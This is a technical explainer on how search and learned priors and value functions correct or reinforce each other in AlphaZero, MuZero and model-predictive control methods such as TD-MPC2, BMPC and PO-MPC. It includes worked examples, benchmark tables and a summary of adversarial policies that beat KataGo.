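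When Spieler and Behnke used Dream-MPC during training as well, it matched or beat MPPI on simpler tasks but scored lower on Dog Run. They attribute this to a lack of exploration. To check, they tested how well two sets of TD-MPC2 value networks predicted the returns of trajectories from BMPC's much stronger policy. Networks from an agent trained without any planner gave almost the same low value to every trajectory, which suggests that the agent had never encountered actions that good. Networks from an agent trained with MPPI also underestimated the returns, but by much less. MPPI's random samples, which look wasteful in any single decision, had led the robot to try actions that the policy prior was unlikely to propose, and the value function had learned from the results.

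## How planner and prior shape each other during training

A planner affects what the networks learn by choosing which actions are tried during training, and the networks in turn affect what the planner does next. In AlphaZero, the policy prior learns to copy the search that it guides. In TD-MPC2, the prior learns to pick actions that the value function rates highly, but the planner decides which actions the robot takes.

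### Copying the search

For every position in a training game, AlphaZero stores the search's visit shares π and the final result z. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the loss that training then reduces:

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a) \log P(a) \;+\; k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where v is the network's value for the position, P is its prior, θ stands for its weights and k is a small constant. The first term pulls the value towards the result. The second is smallest when the prior equals the visit shares, so reducing it distils the search into the prior. The third discourages large weights.

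Distillation usually improves the prior because the search shifts its visits towards moves with high search values. But a move the search never visits gets a training target of zero, even if it is the best move.

Suppose a position has two moves, worth 0.5 and 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, and every simulation returns the true value of the move it tries. Untried moves count as losses, c stays at 1.25, and each search runs 200 simulations. After each search, training moves the prior halfway to the visit shares. The table follows the better move from two different starting priors:

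| Round | Prior, starting at 3% | Visits | Prior, starting at 5% | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 | 5% | 56 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0 | 16.5% | 89 |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0 | 31% | 117 |
| After round 3 | 0.4% | | 45% | |

With a prior of 3%, the search needs about 240 simulations to try the better move, but it stops at 200. Training then halves the prior, so the second search would need about 840 simulations, the third 3,100 and a fourth 11,900, and the program almost forgets the move. With a prior of 5%, the search tries the move at around simulation 100 and finds that it is better, so the program learns it.

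Real training is less regular than this. The loss lowers each move's logit in proportion to P(a) − π(a), which for an unvisited move equals its prior, so the decline slows as the prior shrinks. Searches of this position don't reverse the decline while the move remains unvisited. However, the network uses the same weights for all positions, so success with a similar move in another position can raise the prior again. The noise that AlphaZero adds at the root also sometimes produces a first visit. Gumbel MuZero's training targets don't automatically assign zero probability to unvisited moves.

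Even many visits won't improve the prior if the value estimates guiding them are wrong. Trudeau and Bowling point out that the search improves on the current policy only if these estimates are accurate enough, which depends on the positions the program has trained on. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and draws moves at random only for the first few turns, so it seldom explores unusual positions late in a game. The value function can also be slow to train because each game produces only one result, compared with a new set of visit shares at every move.

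The program Go-Exploit starts many of its training games from an archive of earlier positions. One version fills the archive with positions that occurred in games, and another with positions that the search only looked at. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training. But even the second archive holds only positions that some simulation has reached, so a move that no search has tried adds nothing to it.

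### A prior that learns from the planner's data

TD-MPC2's prior has no search results to copy. It learns to maximize

$$Q(z, p(z)) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(p(\cdot \mid z)),$$

where p is the prior, and the entropy H measures how widely the prior spreads its probability. The planner does not appear in this formula. It matters because it collects the data, so Q learns from the states that the planner reached and the actions that it took there.

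Q's training targets, however, are computed as if the prior chooses the next action. If the planner chooses a different one, the data may contain no example of the prior's action, and Q's estimate for it is an extrapolation. If that estimate is too high, the error enters the target for the previous action, and the prior, which is trained to favour actions with high Q, shifts towards the overvalued action.

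Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, attribute large and lasting errors in TD-MPC2's value function to this policy mismatch. A robot that followed the prior alone would soon correct an overestimate, because it would take the overvalued action and get a lower return than predicted. If the planner rejects that action, the data never include the return that would correct the estimate.

One toy example is a graph of six states, two of them terminal. The agent knows all the rewards and plans one step ahead, but has inaccurate values for the terminal states. When it starts on the left, it always takes the best route, which ends with a reward of 10. It never visits the other terminal state, so its value estimate for that state stays wrong. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse terminal state. An agent that went wherever the value was highest would have visited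 the overvalued state at once and corrected the estimate.

To see why planning delays the correction, suppose the worse terminal state is worth 2 but has an estimated value of 12, and reaching it from the left costs 5. The planner compares 12 − 5 = 7 with 10 for the better state and rightly stays away. An agent that ignores the cost compares 12 with 10, goes to the worse state and discovers that it is worth only 2. From the right, where both routes cost the same, the planner also goes to the worse state.

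In such a small graph, the delay ends as soon as the agent starts on the right. Lin and colleagues argue that correction is much harder in larger problems, because errors spread between states and accumulate over rounds of training, driving planner and prior further apart. They prove an upper limit on the performance gap between the two. The limit in each round includes the previous round's gap multiplied by (1 + γ^H)/(1 − γ^H), which is about 66 for a horizon of three steps and a discount factor of 0.99. They describe the limit as quite loose, and it allows the gap to grow without showing that it does.

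Their measurements are better evidence. They compared the value function's estimate of the return from following the prior with the actual discounted return over 100 episodes. The error was 15% on Hopper-Stand, which has four controls, and 231% on Dog-Trot. On two tasks with a 61-control humanoid, it was 746% for Slide and 2,159% for Run, where the estimate was almost 23 times the actual return. The percentages may exaggerate the problem, since a prior earns very little when the body it controls keeps falling over, and dividing by a small return makes any error look large.

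Spieler and Behnke made the same comparison on Dog Run and found a smaller overestimate, which had become an underestimate by the end of training. They suspect that the mechanism is more complicated than a steady upward bias. Policy mismatch can explain why errors in either direction persist, but explaining why value estimates would be too high requires something more, such as the prior's tendency toward high values.

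Planning offers limited protection from these errors. Lin and colleagues show that a planner depends less on accurate values than an agent that acts on them directly, but they can guarantee a reduction only by a factor of γ^(H−1), which is just 2% with the same horizon and discount factor.

### Keeping the prior near the planner's actions

Lin and colleagues' remedy, also called TD-M(PC)², leaves the planner alone and adds a term to the prior's objective. The prior now maximizes

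$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[\,Q(z,a) - \alpha \log p(a \mid z) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid z)\,\big],$$

where μ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action when it collected the data. The middle term rewards a spread-out prior, and the last one penalizes actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The penalty is strongest where the planner was most certain. If the planner's Gaussian for one control is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the prior's action from 0 to 0.5 lowers log μ by 12.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same move lowers it by only 0.5.

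An older method, LOOP, pulls the planner towards the prior instead. Lin and colleagues decided against this because it restricts the planner's search for better actions. They also found that constraining the prior from the start sometimes held back learning, so they apply the constraint only after the estimated values pass a small threshold.

The final average return across the humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench, excluding Reach, which uses a different scale, was more than double TD-MPC2's. The average gain was slight on seven dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The dog improved a good deal on three tasks, while the humanoid there, which has fewer controls, did about as well as before. The overestimates shrank a lot on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured them.

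The prior may not need the value function at all. In one of their tests, they dropped Q from the prior's objective, so that the prior only imitated the planner. This version did nearly as well as the full method on Dog-Trot and the humanoid's Run task.

### Imitating the planner in BMPC

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains the prior to imitate the planner from the start. Its method, BMPC, applies AlphaZero-style distillation to continuous control. Training minimizes the divergence KL(planner, prior), with a small entropy bonus. The divergence can be calculated exactly because both distributions are Gaussian.

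Stored plans go out of date as the networks improve, but planning again for every stored state would be far too slow. At every tenth training update, BMPC makes new plans for 20 samples and stores them. Each update uses 256 samples, so BMPC replans 0.8% of the samples it trains on, compared with 99% or more in similar methods. This replanning adds 10% to 20% to the training time.

BMPC also changes the value targets. It uses the model to predict the reward and next state for the action the prior would take now, so the targets don't depend on actions in old data. On seven dog and humanoid tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a return of 795, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

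To find the source of this gain, Wang and colleagues tested intermediate versions on Dog Run and Humanoid Run. They first added an imitating prior to TD-MPC2 only to propose action sequences, while the old prior still determined the values. Neither this version nor one in which both priors proposed sequences improved performance. Performance rose only when the imitating prior also replaced the old one in value learning. The benefit on these tasks evidently came through the terminal value, not from better proposals alone.

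The hospital robot shows how this can happen. When the prior entered the tunnel only 10% of the time, the average journey from the tunnel door took 66 seconds, so the planner chose the main corridor. If the prior copies a planner that usually enters the tunnel, and so enters it 90% of the time, the average falls to 34 seconds. Including the ten seconds it takes to reach the door, the tunnel plan then scores −44 against the corridor's −60, so the planner chooses the tunnel from the same candidates as before.

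### Between imitation and value in PO-MPC

TD-MPC2 and BMPC are opposite ends of a scale in the framework of Serra-Gomez and colleagues, called PO-MPC. Its prior p maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[Q(z,a)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p, m),$$

where m is a second network that learns to imitate the planner, and Q also takes account of future divergence from m. (This λ is separate from the temperature in MPPI.) When λ is zero, the prior seeks only high values, as in TD-MPC2. As λ grows without limit, it only imitates, as in BMPC.

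For values of λ in between, the ideal prior is proportional to m(a) exp(Q(z,a)/λ). Suppose the planner chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the second action's Q-value is one point higher. The ideal prior then gives the second action a probability of nearly 100% with λ = 0.1, 23% with λ = 1, and 11% with λ = 9.

The second network also smooths out differences between old and new plans. Suppose two stored plans for the same situation differ on how to pass a bed. One steers left, to −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other steers right, to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the network's output, m, is chosen to minimize the average of KL(plan, m), it is a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, wide enough to cover both plans. Minimizing the average of KL(m, plan) instead gives a Gaussian centred on −0.8 with a standard deviation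 of 0.13, close to the more definite plan. Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that KL(plan, m) helped with climbing stairs, which takes a lot of exploration, and hurt on a balancing task that needs precision. They also report that BMPC's published code uses KL(m, plan), although its paper describes KL(plan, m).

Their main results, with five training runs per task, were as follows:

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | PO-MPC, λ = 0.1 | PO-MPC, λ = 1 | PO-MPC, λ = 9 |
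|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, dog and humanoid | 886 | 936 | 940 | 939 | 938 |
| HumanoidBench | 255 | 590 | 532 | 723 | 744 |
| HumanoidBench, Slide | 174 | 314 | 451 | 733 | 620 |
| HumanoidBench, Balance (simple) | 66 | 87 | 69 | 363 | 690 |

The scores are interquartile means, which exclude the top and bottom quarters of the results. On the DeepMind Control tasks, λ hardly matters. On HumanoidBench, a mixture of the two objectives does best, as long as imitation has enough weight. The overall intervals on HumanoidBench are wide (261 to 868 for BMPC and 438 to 912 for PO-MPC with λ = 9), so the differences on individual tasks such as Balance are more convincing than the average.

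### Changing the rest of the loop in PL-MPC

Errors can also enter outside the prior's objective. PL-MPC, a method from Boyalakuntla and colleagues, keeps the constraint from TD-M(PC)² and changes three other parts of training and planning. It uses three rewards in each value target instead of one, so a fall directly lowers the value of the actions that led up to it. The rewards come from the data, or from the model where the stored sequence is too short.

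PL-MPC also lowers a candidate's terminal value when several value networks disagree about it. Spieler and Behnke's results give this some support. In their tests of BMPC on Dog Run with MPPI, episodes with more disagreement had larger value errors (rank correlation 0.68) and much lower returns (correlation −0.88). But when they added their own uncertainty penalty to TD-MPC2's planner, its scores fell on all three benchmarks. Disagreement seems to be a good warning sign, but penalizing it can also steer the planner away from useful actions.

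Finally, the prior imitates the planner's actions more strongly if they come from successful episodes. An episode with return G gets the weight exp((G − median)/standard deviation), capped at 10. A return one standard deviation above the median gives a weight of 2.7, and one below gives 0.37. BOOM, a related method from 2025, weights the planner's actions by their estimated value instead, so it can reinforce an action because the value function overestimates its value. PL-MPC's weights use the episode's actual return, although this is a crude measure of any single action.

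PL-MPC's largest gains over TD-M(PC)² were on HumanoidBench's hard balancing task, where the average return rose from 98 to 387, and on hurdles, where it rose from 199 to 466. The standard deviations across training runs were 255 and 200. PL-MPC did better on eight of the 13 humanoid tasks and worse on five, including Run, where the average fell from 852 to 658. The three changes also interact. On hurdles, removing the longer value targets raised the average to 530. Starting the weighted imitation later raised the score on the harder sitting task from 635 to 805 but lowered it on hurdles.

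Boyalakuntla and colleagues then tested both methods on a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench onto a nut. With the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results don't reliably rank the remedies. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not include PO-MPC in their comparison, and the same method can score very differently from one paper to the next. On the humanoid's Run task, BMPC scores 828 in Serra-Gomez and colleagues' results but only 358 in Boyalakuntla and colleagues'. On the simple balancing task, Boyalakuntla and colleagues report the higher score, 613 compared with 87.

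### Can a prior that copies the planner outgrow it?

Serra-Gomez and colleagues object that imitation may confine the prior to behaviour close to the planner's. Training the prior only to copy the planner gives it no incentive to try actions the planner neglects, even if the value function rates them highly.

According to the reasoning behind BMPC, the prior can keep improving by imitating the planner because the planner improves too. The planner starts from the prior's proposals and improves on them, so a prior that catches up with the planner gives the next round of planning a better starting point. This works only if planning improves on the prior. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when value estimates are too high for poor action sequences, MPPI gives those sequences too much weight, and the prior learns to imitate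 them.

Another answer is to keep training the prior partly to maximize value, as TD-M(PC)² and PO-MPC do. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest combining imitation with value maximization. However, this also lets the prior drift back towards overvalued actions. PO-MPC with λ = 0.1 scored lower than BMPC on HumanoidBench overall.

Favouring successful episodes, as PL-MPC does, can help the prior surpass the planner's average behaviour, but only if the planner sometimes succeeds. Boyalakuntla and colleagues suggest that PL-MPC gained so little on the humanoid's Maze task because the planner rarely produced a useful trajectory to learn from.

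### What it means when prior and planner agree

A small gap between prior and planner may mean that the prior has learned everything the search found, or that it has kept the search from finding anything else. In the two-move example, the program that started at 3% ends with almost perfect agreement, because the search gives every visit to the worse move and the prior gives that move more than 99% of the probability. The program that started at 5% is shifting toward the better move, but its prior and search still differ after three rounds. The prior gives the better move 45%, and the next search would give it about 69% of the visits.

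Planner and prior can also agree because they rely on the same faulty value function. Wang and colleagues measured how much TD-MPC2's planner improved on the prior's proposals, according to the planner's own scores. The improvement was small on Walker Run, where the prior already performed well, and kept growing on Humanoid Run and Dog Run. But if the value function overrates an action, the prior learns to propose it and the planner scores it highly. The measured improvement can then be small even though both are wrong, so returns from the environment are a better test than the planner's scores.

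By that test, BMPC's prior did learn from search on Dog Run, where the prior alone nearly matched the planner and far outscored TD-MPC2's prior. A better policy that neither had found may still exist. On the simple balancing task, PO-MPC scored 690 and BMPC only 87 with the same kind of planner and world model, so much better behaviour was possible. Serra-Gomez and colleagues suspect that pure imitation can settle on one solution too early. Comparing BMPC's prior with its planner could not have shown that better behaviour was possible. Similarly, comparing visit shares with priors reveals nothing about the neglected move in the two-move example, where a single simulation of that move would have been enough.

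## When search corrects the prior and when it does not

In the two-move example, every simulation returned a move's true value. A real search gets its values from a network, which can assign a move the wrong value as well as too low a prior. If only the prior is wrong, more simulations will usually lead the search to choose the good move. If the value function is wrong too, the search can visit the move thousands of times and still not choose it.

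The result of a game doesn't show which of these errors lost it. Better evidence comes from studies that compare the prior, the network's value and the search value in the same position, or that change one of them and hold the others fixed.

### Move 37 and the strength that search adds

In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised professional commentators, some of whom first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's policy prior, trained on human games, gave the move a very low probability. The commonly cited figure of one in 10,000 comes from the developers' statements to the press, since the AlphaGo paper was published before the match.

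If the figure is right, the search overrode its prior by a wide margin. Under AlphaZero's later formula, a move with that prior and a value gap of 0.2 gets its first visit after about 260,000 simulations. In its chess matches, AlphaZero ran that many in just over three seconds. AlphaGo won the game, which suggests the move was good but doesn't prove it was the best available.

Playing strength is a broader measure of how much search improves on the prior. Silver and colleagues (2017) rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and its network alone at 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over a gap that wide, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. In chess, *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts the gap between AlphaZero and its policy network at about 1,000 points, which gives the network an expected score of 0.3%.

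These ratings don't show how often the search chose a move that the prior rated very unlikely. A network that picks the wrong move 5% of the time makes enough mistakes to lose to an opponent that makes almost none. Search could correct most of those mistakes by choosing the move the network ranked second or third.

### Where planning helps MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) measures how much MuZero gains from using search to compute training targets for its prior, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions at test time. The experiments cover eight tasks, with ten training runs for each: three video games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control tasks. The table gives median scores, where 0% is a randomly initialized policy and 100% is the full system.

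| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets from one step of lookahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and actions at test time | 100% |

With search in both parts of training, the prior alone reached 90% of the full score. Most of the correction had therefore happened during training, as the prior learned what the search found. TD-MPC2's prior doesn't learn from its planner's output, and it left far more for the planner to correct on the dog and humanoid tasks. Search at test time made a large difference to MuZero on only two tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum).

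Giving the trained agents more simulations at test time did not help on average. With 625 simulations, the median score across the seven tasks other than Go was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual budget. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised scores by only about two points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information the agent normally lacks, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

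Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained agents a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and expands every action in turn. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. This agent did much worse than one that only followed the prior. Scores fell just as sharply with the exact simulator. The value function was then the only learned part in use, so it had to be the cause.

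Their explanation is that values are less accurate for actions with low prior probability, because the agent has seldom taken them. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value then tends to pick one whose value is heavily overestimated. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 and has an accurate estimate, while the other four are worth 0.5 and have estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2. At least one of the four looks better than the best action 77% of the time. A low prior can thus limit the effect of unreliable values on the search, and removing that limit is a mistake unless the values are good.

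Hamrick and colleagues found the same limit when they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pacman game and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, more search improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the exact simulator gave larger gains, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved, and they were falling by 3,125 simulations. A correct model of the new maze could not fully make up for a prior and value function trained on other mazes.

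### Move 78

Lee Sedol won only the fourth of the five games. His 78th move, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, is often described as a brilliant play that the program's prior had almost ruled out, and so as the counterpart to move 37. A low prior on the opponent's move can do harm because the search then runs few simulations of that move and plans for other replies.

But once Lee had played the move, its prior no longer mattered. The position after move 78 became the root of the next search, and AlphaGo could use its whole search budget there. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake came at move 79, and that the value network's estimate fell only around move 87. The prior on move 78 therefore can't explain the whole loss. For several moves AlphaGo searched from the actual position and still overestimated its chances, which suggests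 an error in evaluation. Priors deeper in the tree may also have kept the search from exploring the lines that would have exposed that error.

### Positions where policy and value disagree

To tell the two kinds of error apart with certainty, a researcher needs to know the true value of a position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, therefore trained AlphaZero on three solved games: tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. From the network's values they derived a second policy,

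$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}},$$

where s_a is the position after move a and v is its value, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Their measure of misalignment is the divergence KL(π, π_v), where π is AlphaZero's ordinary policy.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that every legal position could be checked. AlphaZero played perfectly, but in about 4% of positions the squared error of its value prediction exceeded 3, out of a maximum of 4. In those positions it predicted a fairly certain loss where the game was won, or the reverse. Errors were greatest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In one example, the policy prior picks the winning move while the value function predicts a loss, so strong play does not reveal the value function's error.

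For the larger games, Grupen and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always forcing the move its search gave the lowest probability. These games reached positions that AlphaZero avoids in ordinary training. They found 10,241 endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four that three separately trained networks all misjudged.

They also proposed a remedy, VISA-VIS. During training, it sometimes chooses moves from π_v instead of from the search. For each position, it also adds the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value differs most from the original's.

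| Misjudged positions | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, squared value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four, squared value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The comparison somewhat favors VISA-VIS, because it used positions that AlphaZero had got wrong. The misalignment scores are also less reliable evidence than the value errors, because misalignment isn't zero even for a perfect network. Suppose one of seven moves wins and the other six lose. With exact values, π_v gives the winning move a probability of only 55%, so a policy that always plays it has a misalignment of 0.59. This may explain why, in tic-tac-toe, a version of AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions had higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero, even though it had almost no large value errors.

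Search also hid errors in AlphaZero's prior by compensating for them during play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which covers the same experiments at greater length, reports that without search, VISA-VIS's policy network played much better than AlphaZero's, though still not perfectly.

### Chess puzzles that a million simulations did not solve

Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on two collections of chess positions that computers misjudge. The Challenge set contains puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. The Penrose set contains 53 positions, many of them fortresses, in which a player with far fewer pieces can hold a draw because the opponent has no way through. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved about two puzzles in each set.

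Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions:

| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Games started from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| The same, with three aids to exploration | 94.11% | 100% |

The aids were starting some games partway through a solution, choosing moves more randomly, and varying the counter for the rule that declares a draw after 50 moves without progress. The search algorithm was the same throughout, so the failures came from what the network had learned. Some of the learning carried over to similar positions. A network trained on a random part of the Penrose set solved 88% of the rest, but when a network trained on one Penrose position and faced a different one, the solve rate was below 12%.

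In the original Penrose position, White can draw by moving the king between white squares. AlphaZero's prior gave every legal move about the same probability, so it didn't keep the correct moves out of the search. The network predicted a win for White, and search changed the estimate to a loss, which was also wrong. In a second position, where both legal moves were correct, the network again predicted a win, but search correctly lowered the estimate to a draw.

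In other fortresses, the error is in the prior. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested several versions of Leela Chess Zero with a million simulations. In many positions the program missed the correct move because it had hardly explored it, and results improved when several of its top moves were considered instead of one. In other positions it chose the right move but misjudged the outcome. A puzzle score would count these positions as successes, even though the program could easily go wrong a few moves later.

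A player that favors different moves may solve a puzzle that another player misses. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten players that share one network, and rewarded all but the main player for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. Each player searches a puzzle separately, and a rule based on their search values then picks one player's move. With 100 million simulations, the team solved 9 percentage points more than the main player alone on a set of 200 hard puzzles from computer-chess enthusiasts, and 1.7 points more on a set from the website Lichess. It gained almost nothing on the other three sets. Teams of different players also beat repeated searches by the main player, so the benefit did not come only from making more attempts.

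The team's diversity often produced the right move, but the rule for choosing among the players failed to pick it because the values were inaccurate. The team would have solved considerably more puzzles if someone who knew the answers had chosen among the players.

In matches against ordinary AlphaZero, the main player was 30 Elo points stronger, and the team was 50 points stronger when the best player for each opening played it. But Zahavy and colleagues identified the best player using hundreds of other games with the same opening, which provide much more information than a search does.

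*Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports similar weaknesses in a simpler game, four-in-a-row. AlphaZero played well but failed 93% of puzzles, and its learned strategies lacked certain features of human play. Adding a value function modelled on human players improved its accuracy by 15%. The addition changed both the policy and the value outputs, so the result doesn't show which one caused the failures.

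### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries lose to human amateurs, but they steer KataGo into positions where its network makes serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues found two strategies, one aimed at the policy prior and the other at the value function.

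The pass-adversary leads KataGo to pass while KataGo is behind under the scoring rules in use, then passes too, which ends the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The reply that refutes KataGo's pass is one move ahead, where the rules give the exact result, so even a short search has a chance of finding it. With eight visits per move, KataGo still lost 88% of games to an adversary that simulated its search exactly, but only 15% to one that modelled just its policy. Wang and colleagues then stopped the attack completely by forbidding KataGo to pass too early.

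The cyclic-adversary, trained against this defended version, needs a different explanation. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and its confidence often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won every game against the defended network without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. Against the undefended network, it won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million. These last two figures each come from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be chance, but the decline from above 95% is clear.

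Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Under AlphaZero's formula and a value gap of 0.2, a search of that size tries every root move with a prior above about 0.001%, so KataGo is unlikely to have lost mainly because its search never tried the saving moves. The value function is a better explanation, and extra visits help slowly because the search averages the values of the positions it reaches. Suppose a move loses the ring and leaves KataGo with a 10% chance of winning, but the network's estimate stays at 90% until the capture is close. If a safe alternative is worth 50%, the losing move's average falls below it only when more than half of that move's simulations reach positions where the estimate has dropped to 10%.

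KataGo's developers tried to repair the network by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network using 32 visits per move, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later networks, and each time a newly trained adversary found another version of the cyclic attack.

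| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Search and retraining both made the attack harder, but neither stopped it. The rows don't measure progress over time, because each retrained network faced a different adversary. Other Go programs share the weakness. The original adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with each program using 100,000 visits per move.

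### A maze whose openings moved

In the Go games, an opponent found errors in a fixed network. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, instead changed the environment after training, which left the network out of date. Their agents move through an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two horizontal walls cross the grid, each with an opening on the left or the right. In the LR maze, the upper opening is on the left and the lower one is on the right. In the RL maze, the positions are reversed. Tamassia and Böhmer trained agents on these two mazes and tested them with one or both openings moved.

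The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by 0.95 for every step, and nothing if it hasn't arrived after 100 steps. No route is shorter than 14 steps, so the return can't exceed about 0.49. Walking into a wall uses up a step but has no other penalty. The network receives only the agent's coordinates, so its outputs don't change when an opening moves. The search uses a correct model of the new maze. This setup tests whether planning with an accurate model can overcome two outdated network outputs.

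Tamassia and Böhmer compared three planners, including standard AlphaZero with the PUCT rule and a version that replaced PUCT with UCT, which uses no prior. They tuned the exploration constant C for both. Both planners try all four moves at a node before comparing them, so the prior can't exclude a move entirely, whereas it can in DeepMind's version.

The paper's own planner, Extra-Deep Planning (EDP), makes three changes. It sets C to zero, so the search always follows the branch with the highest search value and builds a deep, narrow tree. It keeps the useful part of the tree after each step instead of starting again. It also blocks loops by removing any action that leads back to a state already on the current path, including walking into a wall. Like the UCT version, EDP doesn't use the prior to choose which branch to follow, but it still relies on the outdated value function.

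Each curve plots discounted return against planning budget, averaged over ten trained networks with ten test runs each. EDP's curve is above both AlphaZero curves in all the changed mazes. Removing the prior raised AlphaZero's curve in some mazes, including those where it was trained on LR and tested with both openings on the left or both on the right, but the curve remained far below EDP's. When both openings had switched sides, neither version of AlphaZero improved noticeably, even with relatively large budgets, while EDP solved the maze with a small budget.

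The tuning results also suggest that the prior was not the main obstacle. Both AlphaZero versions did best with a C of 0 or 0.1. At 0, PUCT and UCT have no bonus and become the same rule, so an agent can ignore its prior and still fail.

The remaining obstacle is the value function, which still gives high values to squares near the old opening. Suppose it rates the square in front of the closed opening at 0.7 and the best detour at 0.3. When the search tries to move into the wall, the agent stays where it is and the network returns 0.7 again. Only the discount lowers the estimate, by 5% per attempt. The latest estimate falls below 0.3 after 17 attempts in a row, but the search value is an average over all the attempts and takes about 39 to fall that far. The search can also use up more of its budget stepping back and forth between other highly rated squares.

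Loop blocking removes these repetitions at once, so the search runs out of new squares near the old opening and moves elsewhere. When Tamassia and Böhmer removed loop blocking from EDP, EDP's return fell to zero or close to it at every budget in the two mazes with both openings switched. Removing tree reuse or raising C to 1 also lowered the return, but both losses shrank as the budget grew.

Loop blocking also changed where the search went from a square above the lower wall, in an agent that had trained on LR and was now in RL. Without loop blocking, a tree of 512 nodes stayed near the old opening on the right and never got past the wall. With loop blocking, the search spread across the grid, reached the goal several times and made most of its visits there. The prior, value function and model were the same in both cases.

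These are small, deterministic mazes with an exact model, which suits a method that looks for exact repetitions. Tamassia and Böhmer note that with continuous states, the method would need a threshold for deciding when two states count as the same. Loop blocking would not help KataGo much, since the cyclic attack depends on a ring of stones, not a repeated position.

### What it takes to override a prior

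Once the search has tried an unlikely move, the size of its advantage determines how soon it can overtake the move the prior favors. In the earlier two-action example, an advantage of 0.1 began to outweigh the prior after about 150 simulations, while an advantage of 0.01 would need about 16,000. Search is therefore much better at correcting a blunder than at replacing a good move with a slightly better one.

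This assumes that the search values are right. If the network's error is larger than the move's real advantage, more visits reinforce the wrong choice until they reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game. The number of visits that reach such a position depends on its depth. If every step of a plan receives a tenth of the visits of the step before it, ten million simulations at the root leave 100 for a position five moves ahead and one for a position seven moves ahead.

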